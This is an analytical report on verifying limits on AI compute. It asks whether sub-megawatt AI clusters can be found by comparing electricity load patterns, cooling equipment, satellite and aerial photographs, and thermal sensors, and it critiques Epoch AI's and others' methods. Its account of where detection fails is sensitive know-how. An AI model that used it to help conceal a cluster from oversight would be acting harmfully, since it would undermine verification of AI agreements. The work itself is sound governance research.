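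Telephone exchanges, called central offices in the United States, house the switching equipment for phone and internet lines. Koopmanschap and Barten list them among buildings with flat loads, along with refrigeration-heavy buildings and continuous industrial processes, but give no measurements. The claim is plausible because the equipment stays on whether or not people are making calls. CBECS has no separate line for exchanges, so this comparison lacks figures for their number and size.

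### Server rooms and small data centers

A small cluster can also be compared with the computers already in commercial buildings. EIA counted 1.24 million commercial buildings with a server closet in 2018 and 116,000 with a data center. The buildings with data centers averaged 98,300 square feet and used 16.2 kWh per square foot, not far above the 13.6 for offices. So in most of these buildings, the data center is a small part of a much larger load.

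In the survey, computers in buildings with a data center used an average of 1.6 kWh per square foot a year. That is roughly 157,000 kWh per building, or a steady 18 kW, including desktop computers but not cooling. A cluster at the MIRI treaty's limit, two H100 servers, draws about 16 kW in training before cooling, which is about as much as the computers in the average such building. But the buildings vary widely, and a few large data centers could account for much of the total.

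EIA's *Table E5. Electricity consumption (in kilowatthours [kWh]) by end use, 2018* shows that computers used 79 billion kWh across all commercial buildings in 2018, including 25 billion kWh in offices. The total was about 7 percent of commercial electricity use. These figures predate the boom in generative AI, so today's share is probably higher.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their data center counts from a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which estimates that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW and 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. The second range is a 70 percent confidence interval, and Pilz and Heim thought it was likely an undercount because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese facilities. It is also three years old, and companies have since built large data centers very quickly.

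These numbers probably differ from EIA's 116,000 American buildings because Pilz and Heim exclude data centers below 100 kW. The average building in EIA's group used less than 20 kW for computing, so most data centers inside other buildings would fall below that cut-off.

The 2023 report doesn't count sites at a 1 MW threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that the number lies between 1,325 and 30,000, but the lower bound should be 335, the bottom of the range for sites above 10 MW. Interpolating between the middles of the two published ranges gives about 3,400 sites worldwide. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the United States would have a fraction of those sites.

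Newer inventories concentrate on large sites. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centers, for example, includes facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It provides little information about how many 100 kW sites exist.

A small commercial data center has a load pattern very similar to an AI cluster's. The site that Wilkins and colleagues simulated had a load factor of 0.84. A data center that hosts ordinary websites and company software also runs day and night, and its hourly readings may look the same. Electricity use per square foot doesn't help much in telling the two apart either. Koopmanschap and Barten put a 10 MW facility in roughly 2,000 square metres, which gives about 4,100 kWh per square foot a year, the same order of magnitude as the 100 kW container.

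### Crypto mines

Cryptocurrency mining uses power in a similar way to AI training. Specialized machines guess at a mathematical puzzle trillions of times a second, and the owner earns new coins and transaction fees. Electricity is the main running cost, and a machine earns nothing while it is idle.

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mining facilities in the United States. EIA found the maximum electricity use of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. That is an average of 102 MW per site, about a hundred times the upper limit of a sub-megawatt cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the total to all 137 sites, which understates the average at 75 MW. Two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, could each require up to 500 MW.

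EIA's count describes large mines because the agency compiled it from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and letters to Congress, which rarely mention a mine with a few dozen machines. EIA notes that mining can take place on anything from a single workstation to a massive data center, and that small operations are hard to find among millions of electricity customers. Owners also often stack the machines in shipping containers and move them when they find cheaper power.

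Worldwide estimates of Bitcoin mining's electricity use are too uncertain to show how many small mines the count missed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a British research center, bases its estimate on the difficulty of the mining puzzle and the efficiency of the machines. Its global estimate for 2023 was 120 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh), with bounds of 67 and 240. EIA applied the American share of 38 percent, which dates from January 2022, and got 25 to 91 TWh. The 101 known mines would use about 70 TWh if they ran at 80 percent of capacity, which is more than the roughly 46 TWh that the central Cambridge estimate implies for the United States. At the upper bound, the remaining 21 TWh could supply 24,000 mines of 100 kW each. There could therefore be almost no small mines or tens of thousands, and the 36 facilities of unknown capacity would account for part of any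 remainder.

EIA planned a mandatory monthly survey of crypto miners but discontinued it. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of the size of mining operations as an option for the US federal government.

EIA assumed the 80 percent figure based on information from a few miners. It corresponds to a load factor of 0.8 if a mine reaches full capacity at some point in the year. If the mine never does, its load factor is higher, because load factor is measured against actual peak load rather than capacity. Either way, mines are about as steady as a cluster that serves users and somewhat less steady than one on a long training run.

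Electricity prices can give some crypto mines a recognizable load pattern. Large miners in Texas take part in a program that pays big customers to cut their use when the grid is short of power, and miners elsewhere shut down when wholesale prices rise. An office draws the most power on hot afternoons, when such a mine may switch off. A company in the middle of a training run has more reason to keep going, because its chips cost far more than the electricity they use in an afternoon. But a small mine that pays a fixed price per kilowatt-hour saves nothing extra by stopping at the peak, so its load could stay as flat as an AI cluster's.

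### Which loads match a cluster

In the table below, a comparator matches in size if a typical example draws 20 kW to 1 MW on average, and in flatness if its load factor is near the 0.84 to 0.93 of a cluster that runs around the clock. "Partly" means that the load stays substantial at night but still rises and falls with the day. Except for the simulated data center, the load factors come from the opening-hours formula, the refrigeration estimate or EIA's assumption about mines.

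| Comparator | Average load of an example | Load factor | Same size | As flat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of 64,400 sq ft | 100 kW | about 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Strip shopping center | 70 kW | about 0.55 | Yes | No | No |
| Grocery store | 114 kW | about 0.8 | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Nursing home | 90 kW | unknown | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Hospital | 870 kW | unknown | Yes, near 1 MW | Partly | Partly |
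| Cold store | 142 kW (any building with large cold storage) | unknown | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Telephone exchange | unknown | unknown | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Server room inside another building | about 18 kW before cooling | unknown | Yes, for about 16 H100s | Probably, if metered separately | Probably |
| Small commercial data center | 100 kW to 1 MW | 0.84 (simulated) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
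| Small crypto mine | up to 1 MW | about 0.8 or higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine in EIA's count | about 80 MW | about 0.8 or higher | No | Yes | No |

The United States has about 150,000 grocery stores, nursing homes, hospitals and buildings with large cold storage. This total counts some buildings twice, because a supermarket or hospital may also have a large cold store. It also includes some that use less than the 876,000 kWh a 100 kW cluster uses in a year of continuous running, and it leaves out hotels and telephone exchanges. The number of American buildings that resemble such a cluster in both size and round-the-clock use is therefore probably closer to 100,000 than to a million.

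## Cooling equipment and what photographs from above can show

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A cluster that draws a steady 100 kW gives off about 100 kW of heat, about as much as 67 household heaters running at 1.5 kW each. Cooling equipment has to move that heat out of the building, and its last stage usually stands outdoors, on the roof or next to a wall, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it.

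### From kilowatts to tons of cooling

American engineers rate cooling equipment in tons of refrigeration. One ton is 12,000 BTU per hour, or 3.517 kW, which is the rate at which 2,000 pounds of ice absorb heat if they melt over 24 hours. So:

100 kW ÷ 3.517 kW per ton ≈ 28 tons

If 100 kW is the draw of the whole site rather than the heat inside the building, and the PUE is 1.3, the servers account for 77 kW and need about 22 tons of cooling. Most of the remaining electricity runs the cooling equipment, and much of that equipment's heat goes straight outdoors.

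A cooling tower ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4.396 kW. It is larger than the ordinary ton of cooling because a tower must also remove the heat that the chiller's compressor adds. An analyst who applies the ordinary ton to a cooling tower will underestimate its capacity by 20 percent.

The next table converts the cluster sizes used earlier. It uses the servers' nameplate power because designers have to plan for the most heat the servers could produce.

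| H100s | Server heat at nameplate | Cooling needed | Usual equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 6 tons | One direct-expansion unit |
| 104 | 133 kW | 38 tons | Several direct-expansion units |
| 512 | 653 kW | 186 tons | Larger packaged units or an air-cooled chiller |
| 1,000 | 1,275 kW | 363 tons | Two or more air-cooled chillers |
| 10,000 | 12,750 kW | 3,625 tons | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |

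### What the equipment looks like and where else it occurs

A direct-expansion unit is a packaged air conditioner that rejects heat through an outdoor condenser. From above, it looks like a box with one or a few fans on top. Koopmanschap and Barten give the example of Vertiv's SmartMod, a 12-metre container for about 100 kW of computing, with two to six direct-expansion units between the racks. The heat leaves through outdoor condensers, as they write in their appendix, although elsewhere they say that a container like this has no noticeable external cooling. Photographs from above can show the condensers, but they look like the ones that cool a shop.

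Near 1 MW, designers tend to use air-cooled chillers, which cool water for the building and use fans to release the heat outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 1 MW reference designs from Vertiv and Schneider Electric that have air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. Each chiller provides a few hundred tons of cooling, so a 1 MW site needs only one or two, plus perhaps a spare. The chillers are long boxes with a grid of small fans, and they sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same machines.

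Cooling towers reject heat by evaporating water. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the large ground-mounted arrays that data centers use are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. These arrays are the easiest of the three to recognise because the towers stand in rows and each has one or more large round fan openings.

Koopmanschap and Barten report from the federal building survey that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have packaged units and 3 percent have central chillers. The survey covers 5.9 million buildings, so about 2.5 million have packaged units and 180,000 have chillers. Chillers are mostly on bigger buildings, and the buildings that have them hold 19 percent of commercial floor space.

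About 3 percent of commercial buildings have cooling towers, according to EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024). The share is 43 percent for buildings above 200,000 square feet and about 3 percent for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten use this difference to argue that a 10 MW data center would stand out. Such a site fits into roughly 2,000 square metres (about 21,500 square feet), and few buildings of that size have a cooling tower.

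The percentages are weaker support for this than they seem, because small buildings far outnumber large ones. EIA counted only 49,000 buildings above 200,000 square feet, of which about 21,000 would have a cooling tower. Three percent of the other 5.87 million is about 176,000. Nearly nine out of ten buildings with a tower are therefore 200,000 square feet or smaller, though probably toward the upper end of that range, so a tower on a modest building is uncommon but little reason for suspicion.

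The equipment's capacity is a better clue than its type. A common rule of thumb allows one ton of cooling for every 300 to 400 square feet of office. Multiplying a cluster's cooling tonnage by that figure gives the size of office that would need the same amount of cooling.

| Heat from servers | Cooling needed | Office with the same cooling | US commercial buildings above the rounded size |
|---|---|---|---|
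| 100 kW | 28 tons | about 10,000 sq ft | 1.7 million |
| 1 MW | 284 tons | about 100,000 sq ft | 142,000 |
| 10 MW | 2,843 tons | about 1 million sq ft | fewer than 9,000 |

The counts in the last column are too high because they include warehouses and other buildings with little air conditioning. Excluding warehouses leaves about 1.4 million buildings in the first row. Photographs still narrow the search much less than annual electricity records do. Only about 245,000 buildings use at least as much electricity in a year as a 100 kW cluster, and perhaps 10,000 use at least as much as a 1 MW cluster.

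An office needs enough cooling equipment for the hottest afternoon of the year, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time, while a cluster needs its cooling day and night. A photograph shows how much equipment is installed but not how many hours it runs.

At 10 MW, comparing a building's cooling with its size helps the searcher, because a 2,000-square-metre building with enough cooling for a million-square-foot office is very unusual. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion better than the tower percentages do.

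In principle the same reasoning works for small sites, because a photograph shows both the roof and the cooling equipment. A 320-square-foot container with 28 tons of cooling has one ton for every 11 square feet, about thirty times as much cooling per square foot as an office. But telephone exchanges, cold stores, and plant rooms that chill water for a whole campus also have a lot of cooling for their size. And when a cluster occupies only part of a larger building, the ratio of cooling to roof area is closer to normal.

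### Liquid cooling and dry coolers

Newer AI servers often use liquid cooling, in which a coolant flows through metal plates on the chips. This lets operators fit far more computing into a rack, but it does not reduce the heat that has to leave the building. A rack of 72 chips that draws 120 kW needs 34 tons of cooling however the heat gets out.

Liquid cooling can change the outdoor equipment, though. The chips tolerate coolant much warmer than the air in an ordinary server room, so in many climates a dry cooler is enough. A dry cooler is a coil with fans that blow outdoor air across it, like a car radiator, and it has no compressor and evaporates no water. From above it is a flat box with rows of fans, easy to confuse with an air-cooled chiller or the condenser of a big air conditioner. The site may also keep a conventional air conditioner for the parts of the server that the liquid doesn't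 reach.

A liquid-cooled site may therefore have no chiller or cooling tower, and an analyst who searches only for those would miss it. The cooling needed for a given computing speed also falls as chips improve. The 162 H100s that match the 72-chip rack in computing speed would need about 59 tons of cooling at nameplate power.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so photographs from above show only the cooling towers.

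### How sharp the photograph has to be

Most satellite photographs come from electro-optical sensors, which record visible and near-infrared sunlight rather than surface heat. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres of ground per pixel or better for identifying the main features of a data center, and better than 30 centimetres for the fans on air-cooled chillers.

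The size of the fans in pixels explains those limits. The next table assumes a typical chiller fan width of 0.9 metres and takes its cooling tower fan width, 5.5 metres, from a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The 10-metre column is the resolution of Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free.

| Object | Width or length | At 10 m | At 50 cm | At 30 cm | At 5 cm (aircraft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
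| Large cooling tower fan | 5.5 m | under 1 pixel | 11 pixels | 18 pixels | 110 pixels |
| Chiller fan | 0.9 m | under 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Container for 100 H100s | 12 m | 1 pixel | 24 pixels | 40 pixels | 240 pixels |

Fans two or three pixels wide can barely be counted. Direct-expansion units have fewer fans, of similar or smaller size. In a free Sentinel-2 image, the whole container would cover less than a third of one pixel.

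Sharp images are also expensive to buy in bulk. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One pass over 10,000 square kilometres, the size of a large metropolitan region, would cost at least $150,000, and clouds could hide part of the area.

The Federation's report concludes that optical satellite images are much better for tracking construction at a known site than for finding data centers from scratch. The Federation followed the construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before already showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished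 foundations.

Sub-megawatt clusters may be hard to find by looking for construction in overhead photographs. The Ajman project covers 100,000 square metres and took many months of visible work. A cluster of a few racks may go into an existing building, leaving no cleared land, new foundation or new roof to see. The Federation's report makes a similar point about small and medium data centers, which may lack the features that identify large ones.

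### How Epoch AI finds and measures large sites

Epoch AI, which runs the Frontier Data Centers Hub database, has published the most detailed work on photographs of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites and estimate their power.

Researchers usually start by reading company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases. If these give only a city or county, they look through satellite images of the area. For example, reports had placed several Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers found a large patch of cleared land there, looked at the buildings up close and recognised them from an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they find a site by luck. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

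Epoch AI lists three features that together separate an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, often a row of plain rectangular boxes along the side
- a substation, which in the United States is usually a grey slab with electrical equipment and cables on it

Cooling equipment, backup generators and substations are weaker signs of an AI cluster when the site is small. The cooling equipment looks ordinary, many hospitals also have backup generators, and a site below a megawatt seldom needs its own substation.

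Once they have found a site, the researchers identify the type of cooling and count the units. They also count the fans and measure the fans' diameter or the area of the whole unit. A statistical model based on specifications for hundreds of products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

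facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that servers and other computing equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE compares the maximum capacities of the site and its computers, while ordinary PUE compares their energy use over a period. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

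In Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two of the 5.5-metre fans, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At three gallons per minute for each cooling tower ton, that is 48,160 tons, or 212 MW, which is within 1 percent of the model's figure.

Other estimates have been less exact. According to Epoch AI, product specifications mean the true capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another capacity figure for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. The range is this narrow partly because the researchers adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so the comparison is not an independent test. A further analysis put 80 percent of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4. The Federation of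 American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's method gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which has a published capacity of 300 MW.

The largest error came from misidentifying the cooling type. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so the model returned 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

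Some large sites have little visible cooling to measure. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space.

### The same method on a small cluster

Suppose an analyst sees two air-cooled chillers and estimates 150 tons for each. Their combined capacity is 1,055 kW. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, chosen here for illustration, and a peak PUE of 1.4, the formulas give:

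IT power = 1,055 kW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 960 kW

facility power = 960 kW × 1.4 ≈ 1,340 kW

If the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two, the IT power is between about 480 kW and 1.9 MW. At nameplate power, that is enough for 380 to 1,500 H100s. The range is wide, but an inspector could tolerate it.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the building is a data center. Two 150-ton chillers would also suit an office of roughly 100,000 square feet, and the model would return the same 960 kW of "IT power" for it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained that the group looks at cooling because it often knows little else about a site's power, and that from power it can estimate computing capacity and cost. Researchers use the method to measure sites they have already recognised as data centers.

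### What Epoch AI's coverage leaves out

Epoch AI's hub began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten use the same figure, which is now out of date. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because nobody knows exactly how much AI hardware exists or where it all is.

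This percentage is a share of computing capacity, so a few giant sites can raise it a lot. The hub covers 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, an average of 157 MW each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Omaha site at 237 MW, which is well above that average but far from the largest. Matching the hub's 15.1 GW would take about 30,000 clusters of 500 kW each.

Epoch AI also gives priority to the sites with the most computing capacity and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and that together these could hold a significant amount of AI computing. Because the project does not aim to find small sites, its coverage is almost no evidence of how well a determined search for sub-megawatt clusters would do.

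### An image classifier and its four misses

One public test includes some small sites. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released Data Center Classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centers in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four sites below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). A note in the data describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

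Koopmanschap and Barten use this result to support their judgement that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW and may fail below. The pattern fits what is known about cooling equipment, but four sites are very few. If a classifier finds a fraction p of small sites, the probability that it misses four in a row is:

(1 − p)^4

A program that finds half of all small data centers (p = 0.5) would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The upper 95 percent confidence limit for p is about 0.53. Only two of the sites were below a megawatt, and for those alone the limit rises to 0.78. The sample contained nothing near 100 kW, let alone the 20 to 30 kW of a cluster at the MIRI limit.

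The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell from the data whether the classifier begins to fail at, say, 9 MW or 4 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable size. They add that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

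Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the classifier's false alarm rate. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 5,900 commercial buildings in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection mostly conceptual for now. It says a working system would need many training images and would have trouble distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings.

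In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate visual satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year. But they write that the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and that cooling may be the main way to tell data centers from industrial buildings. That difference in cooling largely disappears below a megawatt.

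Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), expect images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Whistleblower programs and records of who holds each chip do not depend on what a building looks like, and Baker and colleagues write that these methods could work even if AI development were split among relatively small clusters.

### Photographs from aircraft

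Drones and crewed aircraft fly much lower than satellites and can resolve details a few centimetres across. A chiller fan that spans three pixels in a 30-centimetre satellite image would span 18 at 5 centimetres. An analyst could count the fans on a rooftop unit with confidence and might be able to identify the model, which would give a fair estimate of cooling capacity even at 100 kW.

Aircraft can also photograph a building at an angle, which shows equipment along the walls. This could help with designs like Amazon's that are hard to analyse from directly above. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video to identify cooling and power equipment and to work out when a site started operating.

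Aerial photographs have less of an advantage over satellite images when the equipment is large. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis, where xAI had permits for 15. The Federation of American Scientists says that satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect aerial photography to stop working at about the same cluster size as satellite photography, because sharper pictures still show only the outside of the building. This may be slightly too pessimistic for sites near a megawatt, where a good view of the equipment could rule out some ordinary buildings. Their estimate seems right at 100 kW, because even a perfect photograph of a common air conditioner does not show what it is cooling.

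Unlike satellites, aircraft also need a country's permission to fly over it, so a government that wanted to protect a facility could refuse the flight. Aerial surveys are therefore most practical where the government cooperates, for instance when it is searching its own territory or has agreed to let inspectors fly.

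## What thermal sensors can measure from orbit and from the air

Thermal sensors can sometimes show whether cooling equipment is running, because it is usually warmer when rejecting heat than when switched off. Photographs can rarely show this. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellite surveillance, a category that covers both infrared and visible images.

### From radiation to temperature

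Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and it gives off more as it warms. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total per square metre:

radiated power = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins (K). One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius, and 300 K is about 27 °C. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. Emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's output that the surface radiates. It is about 0.95 for asphalt, concrete and grass, and much lower for bare metal. At 300 K, a surface with an emissivity of 0.95 radiates about 436 watts per square metre.

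A satellite sensor measures only part of that radiation, in a band of wavelengths that clear air lets through. Software then corrects for what the atmosphere adds and absorbs, and uses an assumed emissivity to calculate the temperature. If the assumed value is 0.95 but the roof's emissivity is 0.93, the result is about a kelvin too low. An unpainted metal roof reflects the cold sky and can look far colder than it is. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) explains that scientists check satellite temperatures against readings from ground instruments taken as the satellite passes.

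Clear air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal sensors use, so the warm air above a condenser adds little to the reading. The sensor mostly records the solid surfaces below, such as the condenser's casing and the roof around it.

The sensor also cannot separate objects within one pixel, so it records their average. Suppose 10 square metres of condenser are 10 K warmer than their surroundings, and the pixel covers 10,000 square metres. The average rises by:

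10 K × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 K

### One hundred kilowatts in a 100-metre pixel

Landsat satellites measure surface temperature at 100 metres per pixel, and each passes over a given place every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates how building materials affect city temperatures. The heat from a 100 kW cluster, spread evenly over one pixel, comes to 10 watts per square metre.

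To find the largest temperature rise this could cause, assume that the surface absorbs all of the heat and can lose it only by radiating. For small changes, each extra kelvin increases the radiation by 4εσT³, or about 5.8 watts per square metre at 300 K. The pixel would therefore warm by:

10 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 1.7 K

The real figure is much lower because outdoor surfaces also lose heat to the air that blows over them. Andy Masley, a writer who has criticised claims about data center heat, uses a combined loss of 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. At the middle of that range, 100 kW would warm the pixel by 0.8 K if all the heat went into the surface.

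But cooling equipment blows most of its heat away as warm air. Masley estimates that in light wind, 2 to 5 percent of a large data center's heat reaches the ground within 1.6 kilometres, and he considers that range generous. The last column of the table below applies the 5 percent figure to a single pixel.

| Heat from the site | Watts per square metre | Rise if the surface can only radiate | Rise if it also loses heat to the air | Rise if 5% of the heat reaches the surface |
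|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 2 | 0.3 K | 0.2 K | 0.01 K |
| 100 kW | 10 | 1.7 K | 0.8 K | 0.04 K |
| 500 kW | 50 | 8.6 K | 4 K | 0.2 K |
| 1 MW | 100 | 17 K | 8 K | 0.4 K |

Random noise in Landsat's thermal readings is roughly 0.1 K or less. The upper bound for a 100 kW site is well above that, but the more realistic figure of 0.04 K is not. Averaging many images reduces the noise, so a 1 MW site might become detectable over time.

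Temperature differences between ordinary surfaces are a bigger obstacle than noise. Masley estimates that on a sunny day buildings are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass. At a difference of 20 °C, replacing 850 square metres of grass with roof or paving warms a Landsat pixel by 1.7 K, as much as the upper bound for the cluster. Replacing just 20 square metres, less than two parking spaces, matches the 0.04 K. Roof colour matters too. In the *HeatMat* simulation of Detroit, dark concrete roofs were hotter than light ones, so repainting a roof could easily change the reading more than a small cluster would.

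### One hundred kilowatts in a 3.5-metre pixel

The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so a condenser's heat is no longer lost in the average of a whole city block.

Little of the heat from this pixel leaves as radiation. By the radiation formula, a surface of 12 square metres would have to be at about 360 °C to radiate 100 kW, but real condensers are only slightly warmer than the air around them. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes measurements at large sites near Phoenix, where air-cooled condensers blew out air 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than the surrounding air.

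If a condenser's casing is 10 K warmer than the roof and fills half the pixel, the reading rises by about 5 K. That is a strong signal, but its size depends on both the roof and the condenser. In full sun, the roof may be hotter than the condenser, so a working unit can appear as a cool patch. At night, the roof cools and the unit appears warm.

A 10,000-square-foot office needs as much cooling as a 100 kW cluster, so on a hot afternoon its rooftop units would be just as warm as the cluster's. The sharper image shows the heat but not whether it comes from computers.

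Attribution is difficult even for much hotter industries. *FusionNet* (2025) describes a method for finding cement plants, whose kilns run at well over 1,000 °C. It reports that earlier thermal methods had trouble separating industrial complexes from the surrounding land because the two had similar thermal signatures. The study's method combines thermal data with images at other wavelengths.

### Which satellites are available

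The next table compares two public sensors with two commercial ones. ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, and its figures in the table are approximate. Hydrosat (2026) sells temperature maps with 30-metre pixels and claims an error below 2 K.

| Sensor | Pixel width | 100 kW spread over one pixel | Noise or error | Time between passes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
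| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 10 W/m² | noise about 0.1 K or less | 16 days each, 8 days together | In service, free data |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 20 W/m² | noise about 0.1 K | 1 to 5 days, at varying hours | Free data |
| Hydrosat | 30 m | 110 W/m² | error below 2 K (company figure) | Not stated | On sale |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 8,200 W/m² | Not stated | Depends on customers' orders | On sale since June |

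Noise is the random scatter between readings of the same surface. The error in a measured temperature also includes mistakes in the assumed emissivity and the atmospheric correction, and is typically a kelvin or more. This error matters less when an analyst compares neighbouring surfaces of the same material in one image, because the surfaces share most of it.

A map's pixels can also be smaller than the area each sensor reading covers. Landsat temperature maps come on a 30-metre grid, but software calculates those values from 100-metre readings. The finer grid makes the map easier to line up with buildings but adds no thermal detail.

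SatVu has had a working satellite in orbit for only part of the past few years. HotSat-1 worked from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of its commercial service on 29 June. The space news outlet Payload reported that SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 in 2026 and eventually wanted ten satellites, which could revisit a site up to 20 times a day.

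Until then, coverage will limit any search. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so covering a metropolitan region of 10,000 square kilometres once takes 625 scenes. Clouds also block thermal infrared. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather", but an infrared camera cannot provide this when the sky is overcast.

HotSat-2 senses mid-wave infrared (SatVu, 2026), while Landsat uses longer wavelengths. Warming a surface from 300 K to 301 K increases its emission by about 4 percent at 4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), but by only about 1.5 percent at 11 micrometres. Hot objects therefore stand out more at the shorter wavelengths, but daytime images at those wavelengths also include reflected sunlight, which an analyst has to separate from emitted heat.

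SpaceNews lists Aistech and the German companies OroraTech and constellr among SatVu's competitors. Aistech has two satellites, Hydra 2 and Hydra 3, operating as of July 2026, according to nanosats.eu's *Hydra 8 Spacecraft*. Governments may have better sensors than these companies. The United States is believed to have powerful thermal satellites and to share their images only with its closest intelligence partners, according to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026).

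The headline of that article is misleading, because infrared radiation from inside a building does not pass through its roof or walls. A thermal camera records the building's outer surface, and analysts infer activity inside from the places where heat reaches that surface.

### The Rockdale image

On 16 December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution (SatVu, 2025). The company says the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the site are active. It presents thermal imaging as a way for investors, regulators and grid operators to check whether a data center is running.

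The claim is plausible because working transformers and cooling equipment give off heat. But it comes from SatVu, which sells the images, and its announcement includes no comparison with the mine's electricity records and no figure for the site's power. Two mines in Rockdale could each draw up to 500 MW according to the EIA, and other figures for the larger one go up to about 700 MW. Even at 500 MW, the mine would draw 500 times as much power as the largest sub-megawatt cluster.

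SatVu described the image as showing "near-real-time activity". But HotSat-1 had stopped working two years before the release, and HotSat-2 had not launched. If the image came from SatVu's own satellite, it almost certainly dates from 2023.

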